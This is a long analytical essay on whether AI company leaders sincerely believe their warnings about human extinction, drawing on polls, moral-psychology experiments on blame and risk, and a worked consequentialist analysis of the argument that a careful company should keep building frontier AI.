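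The founders' fears are also older than their companies. Altman wrote about the threat in February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI existed, and Musk warned of it long before he had xAI to promote. Altman didn't always sound frightened. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* quotes him predicting at a 2015 conference that AI would probably end the world, but that "there'll be great companies" first. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. If extinction talk was good advertising, it is odd that he dropped it when he had much more to sell. A cynic could reply that he no longer needed it to attract money. He may also simply have changed his mind.

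Reports from the companies' own staff are more direct evidence of whether the warnings are sincere. If the warnings were advertising, one would expect staff to be alarmed in public and calm in the office. Coxon described the reverse, and Marks said that concern rises with seniority, though both were speaking about their colleagues.

Signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports a survey of early signatories to that year's letter asking for a six-month pause. The researchers wanted to know the signatories' motives because they thought it almost certain that some did not firmly believe in existential risk. An executive could likewise have signed the 22-word statement for several reasons.

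Lobbying is the strongest argument that the warnings are insincere. Someone who thinks AI could well kill everyone should welcome rules that slow all the competitors at once. A sincere person can still think that a particular bill is badly drafted. But a company that calls for regulation and then opposes specific bills will look insincere, even if its leaders believe their warnings.

Still, it seems unlikely that the founders made up their fears. Calo, who knows many of the signatories, thinks most of them are genuinely concerned, but he also writes that "Doomsaying is great marketing". Both can be true, because people can make money from advice they sincerely believe, as a dentist may when telling patients to come twice a year.

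If the warnings were meant as marketing to the general public, they seemed to be working poorly by 2026. Fast Company cites an NBC poll from March in which 57% said the technology's risks weren't worth its potential benefits. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which only 18% of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) allows that the executives may be honest, and points out that their talk could backfire if it leads voters to push for regulation. Investors and corporate customers may react differently, however, and a company can still benefit if a warning that frightens away some households persuades a bank that it needs the product.

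### What pollsters have asked

No published poll or experiment appears to have asked people directly whether AI executives believe their own warnings about extinction. YouGov's daily question *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (November 2026) came fairly close, but a person can consider Sam Altman untrustworthy in general and still think he truly fears superintelligence.

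The closest test is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), a survey of 1,087 US adults from March and April 2026. People spoke their answers into a microphone, so they could raise points the pollster hadn't thought of. One question quoted Musk's claims that AI is an existential risk and a much greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks. His warnings resonated with many, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risks. Several mentioned the contradiction of warning about AI while building it, without being prompted. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to the task than most.

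This shows that ordinary people notice the contradiction, but "several" could be a very small share of 1,087. The question was also about managing the risk, which requires competence as well as sincerity. People also have strong feelings about Musk that have little to do with AI. When Slingshot asked people about his ownership of the chatbot Grok, their answers depended more on what they already thought of him than on the product.

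The pollster Morning Consult did include the word "sincerely" in a survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, gives the share who agreed with each of 32 statements about US AI companies, half of them favourable and half critical:

| Statement about AI companies | Agreed |
|---|---|
| They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| They prioritise profit over the public good | 31% |
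| There is a real risk their products will end human civilisation | 20% |
| They are sincerely interested in limiting their products' potential harms | 13% |
| They are upfront about their products' limitations and potential risks | 13% |
| Their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |

People seem to have agreed with few statements of any kind. Even the most popular favourable one, that the companies make information easier to access, got only 31%, so we can't conclude that 87% think the companies insincere. A third of the public (33%) complains that the companies say too little about the risks, which is nearly the opposite of accusing them of scaremongering. Many of these people probably had misinformation or job losses in mind. None of the 16 critical statements was about the companies exaggerating the danger, so people who think the warnings are marketing had no way to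 say so.

British polls give some indirect evidence that people believe what executives tell them. Nearly six in ten people in the UK agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). But they may have feared for those jobs before they heard of Amodei, and losing a job is much easier to imagine than human extinction.

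LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes an Opinium poll in September 2026 in which almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could one day threaten humanity. Around a third of those aged 18 to 34 said so. Hardly anyone would cut down on a product because of a warning they took to be an advertisement for it, so these respondents seem to have taken the danger seriously. But people often give unreliable reasons for changing a habit. Some may also have believed the press or King Charles, who had spoken of AI's "existential dangers", without forming any view of the companies' sincerity.

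### Hypocrisy, and whether admitting it helps

The respondents who noticed Musk's contradiction were close to calling him a hypocrite. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) argues that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signalling that they behave well, rather than for being inconsistent or weak-willed or for doing things they know to be wrong. A person who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat, and if they do, others resent the undeserved credit.

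In one online study, the researchers gave 619 participants four scenarios each about characters who might have done something wrong, as Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes. In one of them a member of a track team used performance-enhancing drugs, and in another a student cheated on a take-home exam. The paper builds its case over four studies:

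1. Condemning a wrong makes the speaker look morally good.
2. It does so more convincingly than if the speaker directly claims to behave well.
3. People judge hypocrites even more harshly than people who lie outright about their own morality.
4. "Honest" hypocrites, who condemn something but admit that they do it too, escape the harsher judgement.

The third result is hard to explain if people object only to inconsistency, because an outright liar's words don't match their conduct either. The fourth supports the signalling theory most directly, because people become more lenient when the admission removes the deception but leaves the inconsistency.

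A company that warns about AI while building it resembles the honest hypocrite in doing both openly. It differs from the characters in the scenarios because it usually describes a danger without condemning anyone for creating it. That difference may not matter much, since the philosopher Piovarchy argues that a signalling theory also explains why hypocritical statements that blame nobody are objectionable.

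But a warning can also signal that the company is more careful than its rivals, which Fast Company calls a "responsibility flex". If the company is no more careful, it is claiming credit it hasn't earned, and the theory predicts that people who find out will resent it. They would also have reason to resent it if Coxon is right that senior staff sound calmer in the press than in private. In both cases the company would be concealing something, unlike when it openly builds the technology it warns about.

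Huppert and colleagues (2023) studied people who take nuanced but realistic positions on lying, and a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology concludes that admitting to moral nuance can hurt a person even more than hypocrisy does. "This could kill everyone, and we think it is right for us to build it carefully" is a very nuanced position. The two lines of research therefore suggest different reactions to a candid AI company.

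Neither study looked at companies, or at wrongs on anything like this scale; a student who admits to cheating on an exam, for example, has harmed few people. A company that is open about the danger can avoid being condemned for deceit, but people may still condemn it for the danger itself.

### What company reputations show

People do not seem to strongly punish companies for warning of extinction while building AI. Anthropic warns the most, yet it came 15th in the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of the reputations of America's most visible brands. OpenAI came 68th. In Axios's comparison by party, Anthropic's score differed by 1 point between Republicans and Democrats, while OpenAI's was 1 point higher among Republicans in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

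Anthropic's advantage looks much smaller in Morning Consult's figures. In March and April 2026, 17% of US adults trusted Anthropic, 9% distrusted it, and 73% had no opinion on whether to trust it. For OpenAI, the figures were 32%, 23%, and 44%. Net trust (trust minus distrust) was +8 for Anthropic and +9 for OpenAI. Anthropic led only among people who had an opinion, about 65% of whom trusted it, compared with 58% for OpenAI. If the people who rated Anthropic for Axios Harris were mostly those who already knew the company, its high rank reflects the views of an unusual minority.

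Those who had heard of Anthropic may also have been thinking of its dispute with the US military rather than extinction. Earlier in 2026, the company had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Trump administration responded by blacklisting Anthropic, and OpenAI signed a deal with the military instead. When Slingshot asked about this, people from both parties praised Anthropic. One 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said it "should get a medal" and called OpenAI "traitors to humanity".

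The dispute also makes the partisan figures harder to interpret. Republicans trust most AI companies more than Democrats do, perhaps partly because Trump has embraced the technology. The gap for Anthropic is tiny, which could mean that its reputation has little to do with party. It could equally mean that the quarrel with Trump lost Anthropic the extra Republican trust that its competitors have.

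Other companies don't fit a simple link between warnings and reputation either. Musk has been warning for longer than almost anyone in the industry, yet his company xAI is the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands Morning Consult tracks, among people who have heard of each one. Grok's sexualised images of women and children, which outraged many of Slingshot's respondents, are an obvious alternative explanation. Google's Gemini gained the most trust of ten leading AI brands over the year to April 2026, rising 6 points, while Anthropic gained 1.4 and OpenAI lost 2.2.

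Both sets of ratings also predate the warnings of September 2026. Most of the public had no view of Anthropic when Morning Consult asked, and many people will since have first heard of it through an employee who resigned, saying the company was gambling with their lives.

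## How people judge those who knowingly put others at risk

Coxon complains that the companies are "gambling with our lives", an accusation people also make against drunk drivers and employers who leave dangerous machines unguarded. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have studied these judgements for decades, but mostly with stories about cars, hospitals and boardrooms. Applying their results to AI companies takes some guesswork, and a few of the results fit badly.

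### Recklessness, and the word "unjustifiable"

Under the Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, people act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk and their conduct is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent, which is less serious and often not a crime. The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

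Most of this definition is easy to apply to an executive who says in public that AI might kill everyone. The executive is plainly aware of the risk. The law sets no percentage at which a risk becomes substantial, but Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would surely qualify. For comparison, firing a six-chamber revolver with one bullet at someone carries a 17% chance of killing one person. Nearly the whole dispute between the companies and their critics is about whether the risk is "unjustifiable".

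A surgeon may operate knowing that the patient has a 30% chance of dying on the table. The surgeon consciously takes a substantial risk with someone else's life, but people don't generally call it reckless if the patient would otherwise die within a month. AI companies defend themselves similarly, saying that humanity is already in danger from less careful developers and that a careful company at the front reduces the total danger.

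This defence makes a claim about facts and a claim about values. The factual claim is that others would build the technology anyway and that taking part makes the outcome safer. Under the Code, a jury would consider the circumstances known to the person who took the risk, which helps a company with good grounds for thinking its rivals are close behind. But the jury, not the defendant, would decide whether those circumstances justified the risk. The surgeon also has an advantage that no AI company has, because the patient agreed to the operation.

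### Harm they saw coming

When ordinary people judge someone's actions, they care about what that person knew. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is identical except that the programme helps the environment.

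Of the people who read that the chairman harmed the environment, 82% said he did so intentionally. Of those who read that he helped it, 77% said he did not do so intentionally. His motive was the same in both cases, and he knew equally well what would happen.

Knobe then moved the story to a battlefield to check that the result wasn't limited to companies. A lieutenant who wants to capture a hill sends a squad into the line of fire, knowing that some of the soldiers will die and saying he doesn't care. 77% of participants said he had put them in the line of fire intentionally. In a version where the order incidentally moved the soldiers out of danger, 70% said he hadn't done that intentionally. The study had only 42 participants, but *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the research, lists replications with other stories, in other cultures and at different ages. Philosophers still disagree about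 the explanation.

Across both experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when the side effect was bad and 1.4 out of 6 for praise when it was good. If people judge AI companies the same way, a company that knowingly risks a catastrophe can't expect much credit for benefits it produces along the way, at least if people think it cared only about money. It would also have a weak defence if the catastrophe happened and it said it had never wanted that.

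Knobe's chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, though, whereas Amodei and Hassabis say they care a great deal. Someone who thinks their warnings are sincere may see an anxious person making a terrible choice, while someone who thinks the warnings are marketing may see a person as indifferent as the chairman. Knobe's characters also knew that the harm would happen, and it did. His experiments don't show how people judge someone who foresees a one-in-ten chance of harm, or how they judge that person before the outcome is known.

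### Acting and allowing

People also tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful failures to act. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron tested this in 1991 by keeping the motive and the result the same and varying only whether the person did anything. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before their match and knows the man is allergic to something in a restaurant's house dressing. The player recommends the dressing in one version, and in another he keeps quiet when his opponent orders it himself.

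Participants often thought making the recommendation was worse than staying silent, even though the player hoped for the same result in both cases. Many of them reasoned that the silent player hadn't caused the illness. Others saw no moral difference.

Training a more powerful model is an act. If the tennis result carries over, people should blame the company that builds a dangerous system more than a company that stays out while somebody else builds it, or a government that could have stopped both. A company that defends itself by saying that staying out would have been worse therefore has to persuade people that staying out is a choice it would have been responsible for. The tennis story suggests that many people don't naturally think of inaction that way.

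Two differences could lead people to judge AI companies less harshly. The tennis player wants his opponent to be ill, while no AI executive has said they want anyone to die. Building an AI is also less directly connected to a death than recommending a dressing is to a rash. Thousands of employees contribute, most of them in small ways, and in the feared scenario the AI itself does the killing. Some people might partly blame the AI, or decide that no single person did enough to deserve much blame.

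### Weighing lives against gains

Ford is the standard example of a company that people condemned for weighing safety against cost. Its Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could rupture in a rear-end collision. According to MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, there was tremendous controversy when it emerged that Ford had used a benefit-cost analysis to decide against an eleven-dollar safety alteration to each car. The document at the centre of the controversy valued a human life at about $200,000. It estimated that the change would prevent roughly $50 million worth of deaths, injuries and burnt vehicles but cost $137 million.

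The popular version of this story is partly wrong. Gary Schwartz, a law professor, pointed out in 1991 that Ford had prepared the document for federal regulators. It covered fuel leaks in rollovers for cars and light trucks throughout the United States, not rear-end collisions in the Pinto. The outrage was real, but the case doesn't show whether people objected to the calculation itself or to a car that burned its passengers.

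An experiment can separate these, and the economist Kip Viscusi ran one. He introduces it in *Corporate risk analysis* with a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Punitive damages are meant to punish a company rather than compensate its victims. According to the paper, the jury made the award partly because General Motors had analysed fire risks alongside the cost of design changes.

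In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. The versions differed in whether the company had carried out a risk analysis and, if so, what kind. Even a sound analysis did not make people less likely to award punitive damages. According to one summary of the research, analysis made such awards more frequent, but the safer reading is that of the published abstract, which claims only that analysis didn't reduce them.

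People also imposed a larger penalty when the company followed government practice and put a higher value on human life, even though that valuation would make the company spend more on safety. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it. A company that values a life at several million dollars has given the jury a large figure to start from.

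A later experiment by Viscusi (2002) again found that mock jurors punished companies for balancing risk against cost, though the size of the award depended on how the trial presented the analysis. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared the citizens with a sample of state judges. He found that the citizens made particularly large errors when the probability of harm was low and the potential loss was great, while the judges were less inclined to demand zero risk.

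Viscusi calls these errors because he judges the jurors by economic efficiency, under which a company should pay for a safety measure only if it is worth more than it costs. A juror might reasonably object that the company keeps the savings while its customers suffer the burns. The efficiency standard leaves out who benefits and who is harmed, so some of what he counts as error may be a moral view he doesn't share.

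An AI company that estimates the chance of a catastrophe, publishes the estimate and keeps building the technology has done something very like a corporate risk analysis. Viscusi's results suggest that even a careful estimate won't protect the company from blame. But his jurors knew that an accident had happened, and they were judging a trade between safety and money, whereas AI companies say they are accepting some risk to life to reduce a greater one.

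Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 how much this difference can matter. Participants read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to save a sick boy. In one version, the alternative was to spend the million dollars the operation would cost on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock called this a taboo trade-off because it sets something sacred against something ordinary. In another version, the alternative was to save a different sick child, which he called a tragic trade-off.

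People thought better of an administrator who agonised over which of two children to save. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to choose between saving a child and saving money, even if he saved the child, apparently because they felt a decent person wouldn't have needed to think about it.

People's judgment of an AI company may therefore depend heavily on which trade-off they think it is making. They may respect its long strategy documents and visible worry if they accept that it is choosing between two dangers, but will probably find the same documents damning if they think it is choosing between humanity and its revenue. Nearly a third of Americans already lean towards the second view, judging by Morning Consult's survey.

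### Risks that people did not choose

People accept far more danger when they choose it, as skydivers do, than when someone imposes it on them, as a local power station might. Chauncey Starr, an engineer, tried to measure this difference in 1969. He compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits, assuming that society had by then settled on risks it could accept. He concluded that people tolerate voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, and that people seem to judge how much risk to accept by comparing it with the death rate from disease.

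These figures allow a crude calculation for AI. Disease kills a little under 1% of the population each year. If people accept voluntary risks up to about that level, they should accept involuntary ones only up to about 1 in 100,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade comes to at least 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, which is about 1,000 times that limit.

But the cube rule could cancel this out. AI companies promise at least ten times the benefit, which would justify 1,000 times the risk. I wouldn't rely on either result, because Starr drew his curve from ordinary technologies that had long accident records and couldn't kill everyone. He also assumed that people accept the risks they live with, but they may be uninformed or powerless.

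Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rank 30 hazards by risk. Slovic's 1987 review in *Science* reports that college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, put nuclear power first, while experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths a hazard causes each year. Other people's depended on how new and poorly understood the hazard was and how much they dreaded it. Dread was strongest when a hazard was uncontrollable, fatal, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it affected. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

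Superintelligence would score near the top on nearly every one of these, and nobody outside the companies agreed to the risk. Using a chatbot to write a cover letter isn't consent to it, and people who never use the products face the same danger as those who do. This is consistent with large majorities wanting independent safety standards even if they slow development.

Slovic also argued that an accident can alarm people out of proportion to the damage it does if they take it as a sign of worse to come. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time but changed the whole industry. The July attack on Hugging Face looks like this kind of accident, yet the share of Americans who expect AI to do them more harm than good did not visibly change. Perhaps the attack was too technical to frighten anyone, or perhaps people find it hard to dread something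 they find useful for tasks like homework.

People can also dread something without blaming anyone for it, as they do with earthquakes. Slovic's findings do more to explain why the public would want someone to control AI than why it would think the people building it are wicked.

### When the harm is everyone's death

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a comparison that partly tests whether the public judges people most harshly for risking human extinction. It has three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Almost everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit thought the step from 80% to 100% was far worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%, because it also destroys the whole human future, but he expected most people to disagree.

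He was right about most people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019, *The Psychology of Existential Risk*) put the question to 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, giving different groups different versions of the story. Among those who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, the figures below show the share who thought the last step was the worse one.

| Version of the story | Britain | United States |
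|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, and participants read a reminder about the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| It kills people, and survivors would go on to a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, people seem to think mainly about the victims. They pay more attention to the loss of the future when the story has fewer human deaths in it, or when somebody mentions the future. (The American result for sterilisation is too close to the unprompted one to be sure of a difference.)

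A member of the public who condemns an AI company for risking extinction is probably thinking of billions of deaths, and might condemn it almost as strongly for risking the deaths of 80% of people. Losing the long future that preoccupies many AI researchers may add little to that condemnation. Executives could accidentally make that loss matter more by promising a wonderful future, since people may then feel there is more to lose. The executives would say, however, that this future depends on building AI.

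These experiments measure how bad people think an outcome is, and people who agree on that can still disagree about how wrong it is to risk it. People also don't all agree that extinction would be bad. In a study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans said it would be. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) added a neutral option in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples said extinction would be bad. Most of the others said it would be neither good nor bad, and 6% to 9% said it would be good.

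People can also care about extinction without making it a priority. In the same research, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society. But another sample ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues on average, behind law and order and just ahead of transport. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the most potential.

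### Whether admitting the danger is worse than denying it

Suppose two companies are building the same system. One says there is a 10% chance it will kill everybody, and the other says there is no chance. Both expose the public to the same danger, but the first may well get more of the blame. Knobe's participants judged a man harshly for harm he knew about, and Viscusi's participants gave companies no credit for studying the risk. The law could also find the first company more culpable, because a company that admits the danger is aware of it and could be reckless, while one that sincerely denies it is at most negligent.

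If people blame companies for being candid about a danger, companies have a perverse incentive to stop measuring it, or at least to stop writing it down. Car makers who consider how a jury might judge them have the same incentive.

People can also be culpable for refusing to learn about a risk. American criminal law treats people who deliberately avoid the truth much like people who know it. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, the person must believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A company that disbanded its safety team because it feared what the team might find could be culpable by that standard, morally if not in court.

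The reply works less well against someone who has looked at the argument and rejected it. Huang has certainly heard the argument that AI could cause extinction, and he puts the chance for 2030 at zero. If he means it, he isn't hiding from the evidence. A critic can still say that people whose mistakes could kill others have a duty to check their reasoning unusually carefully, and that it is hard to be so sure when hundreds of researchers and executives have signed a statement to the contrary. That is a serious charge of carelessness, but many people think it is worse to see a danger clearly and impose it on others anyway.

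The little evidence about actual companies doesn't show that the public punishes candour. Anthropic warns the most and still has a good reputation among people who know it, and participants in the hypocrisy experiments also judged people who admitted their faults more favourably. Neither finding shows whether candour reduces blame for deceit by more than it increases blame for the danger. A good way to test this would be to describe the same company to all participants, vary only what its chief executive admits, and ask how much blame he deserves before anything has gone wrong.

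### Objections that benefits do not answer

The discussion so far assumes that people weigh trade-offs, even if they do so differently from an economist. Some opposition to AI is instead a conviction about right and wrong. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Victória Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues, examines how attitudes to AI become such convictions. This change, called moralisation, makes people less open to trade-offs.

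One study found that American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 used moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for genetically modified food and vaccines. The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Between 6% and 44% opposed each use outright, and an earlier version of the paper says that most participants did not oppose using AI. But most of the opponents showed three signs of moral conviction. They would still object if the benefits were great and the risks small, they thought a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and they thought it would be wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs.

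People who objected to one use of AI on moral grounds also tended to object to the others, which suggests they were reacting to AI in general more than judging each product separately. But they usually gave practical reasons. Someone who complains about errors or electricity use may also have a moral objection that better accuracy and cleaner power wouldn't resolve.

The strongest evidence comes from participants' later behaviour. After 75 days and again after 573 days, the researchers gave some of them a task in which using AI would help them. Those who had moralised AI more were more reluctant to use it, and AI use was 42% lower for each standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically differ from the average) of moralisation. People don't usually give up an advantage because of an opinion they gave a pollster a year and a half earlier, so the attitude seems real and lasting.

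Inzlicht has his own view of AI. In his introduction to an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he calls it a "normal technology" and complains that otherwise smart people lose their minds about it. Saying that you would oppose something whatever its benefits can be a failure to think, but it can also be a considered principle, and most people would say it about slavery.

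The study covered particular uses of AI, not extinction or the companies. Objections to those uses may differ from objections to the companies. Someone who condemns OpenAI because its technology might kill everyone objects to a consequence and should relent if somebody proved the technology safe, but that proof wouldn't sway someone who thinks a machine should never write a love letter. A company that mistakes the first person for the second will wrongly conclude that no amount of safety would satisfy them.

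### How much risk people would accept

Some critics might be satisfied if the risk were low enough, but most polls on AI don't show how low it would have to be. Pollsters mostly ask how likely a catastrophe is or how worried people are. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, for example, two-thirds of American adults thought that advanced AI developed without proper safeguards was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", with "likely" defined as a chance of 61% or more. The same people might tolerate a 5% chance of such harm, or no chance at all.

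*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports how 166 experts responded in 2024 to 98 statements about thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which a developer would have to act. Members of the public could contribute through a parallel consultation, but its respondents are unlikely to resemble the general public. The survey started from the premise that nobody yet knows which thresholds would be appropriate or how to set them.

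Coleman and colleagues asked ordinary people how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%. These thresholds don't show how much risk people would let an AI company take with their lives. A person can rank healthcare above preventing extinction and still be furious with a company that adds one percentage point to the danger.

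The researchers also showed that such a number can change easily. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, they first asked half the participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Those participants then gave a median of 9.5% for human extinction, compared with 20% among people who weren't asked about the city, though their priorities stayed the same. Polls on what chance of extinction people would accept from AI might also get different answers depending on the preceding question.

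## The consequentialist case for building, and where ordinary judgement parts from it

Anthropic defends building AI by arguing that the chance of extinction would be higher if it stayed out. It doesn't argue that people ought to accept a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who believes the company's argument can find the danger appalling and still think it is right to build.

### The argument in four premises

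Anthropic hasn't set the argument out as a proof, but its texts contain all the steps:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not this company does.
2. A careful builder makes a catastrophe less likely than whoever would take its place.
3. Being at the front buys influence over research, industry norms and law.
4. The benefits of powerful AI are very large.

The conclusion is that a careful company should build, and should try to stay at or near the front.

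The first three premises appear in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The constitution calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is "coming regardless", the company would rather see developers who care about safety lead the field than leave that role to others. Commercial success is part of the plan because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

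In support of the fourth premise, Amodei predicts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Not building it, he writes, would deprive humanity of these benefits or hand AI to authoritarian powers. He also calls building it too fast "reckless", a charge his critics make against him.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how one company could make the others safer. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that competitors can copy, and it adopts practices that attract good staff. When a recruit says they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more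 interested in the practice.

The first premise is hard to deny for any single company in 2026. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would carry on. The premise was weaker when these companies were young and there were fewer of them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the broader idea that the technology is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. That can be true even if no single company's exit would stop the others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country, whereas Anthropic concludes that it should keep building.

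The first premise also weakens the fourth. If someone will build powerful AI anyway, most of the benefits will come anyway, and a company can claim credit only for what it adds, such as an earlier cure. So even if a world without disease is an excellent reason for humanity to want AI, it is a much weaker reason for one more company to build it. Amodei could answer that an authoritarian state would keep the benefits for itself.

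### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 12% risk that AI kills everyone if a certain company doesn't exist. The company's safety work lowers the risk by *s* percentage points, including the effect of any good practices that its competitors copy. But it also makes competitors hurry, which raises the risk by *r* points. The risk with the company is then 12 − *s* + *r*. With 8.2 billion people alive, each point equals 82 million expected deaths.

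| | *s* | *r* | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths, compared with no company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't exist | – | – | 12% | – |
| Its safety work outweighs the extra racing | 2 | 1 | 11% | 82 million fewer |
| The extra racing outweighs its safety work | 2 | 3 | 13% | 82 million more |

"Expected deaths" means the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, so nobody thinks exactly 82 million people will die. A consequentialist can use the measure to compare a small change in a huge risk with other things that save or take lives. Founding the company would be among the best things anyone has ever done on the middle row and among the worst on the bottom row, though the founders might have the same intentions and the safety team might do equally good work in both cases.

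The 12% has no effect on the comparison. If the risk without the company were 3% or 40%, the company would still do good when *s* is larger than *r* and harm when *s* is smaller. So neither the company nor its critics can settle the argument by showing that the danger is real or enormous.

The benefits complicate this slightly. Roughly 60 million people die each year from all causes. If the extra racing brought cures forward by a year and so prevented 20 million deaths, that would offset about a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk. A company that raised the risk by 0.2 points on balance, or about 16 million expected deaths, could then still claim to save more lives than it endangered, but not if it raised the risk by a full point.

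### Who estimates the two numbers

Nobody has measured *s* or *r*, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because that would require knowing what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies would have done if Anthropic had not existed.

Amodei writes that a leading company can pull the others upward with more force, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate the size of either effect. He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks its record validates the strategy. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, which makes the need to lead less pressing.

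Anthropic's history suggests that *r* has grown. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Holding a model back until others catch up helps keep *r* small. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. By September 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. It is difficult for a company in that position to avoid speeding up its competitors.

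The company that estimates *s* and *r* also benefits from a favourable answer, and it could get them wrong without being dishonest. Suppose the true values are *s* = 2 and *r* = 3, so that the company makes things worse. If its leaders overestimate the good they do by half and underestimate the racing they cause by a third, they will believe that *s* = 3 and *r* = 2, and will sincerely report that they are saving 82 million expected lives. People judging their own work often make errors of that size.

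Even unbiased estimates can lead to bad decisions when anyone whose estimate favours acting is free to act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. For example, five people might each be thinking of founding an AI company, when any of them would raise the risk by one point. If each makes an honest estimate with a typical error of two points in either direction, each has about a 31% chance of wrongly concluding that they would lower the risk. If their errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one of them will reach that conclusion and start a company. The people who run AI companies are therefore not a random sample of those who considered founding one, and their confidence is weak evidence that they are right.

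Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its work on AI might have biased its view that rapid progress was more likely than not. Samuel Marks, one of its safety researchers, has said that developers keep building AI partly because of "commercial incentives" and their belief that they are racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

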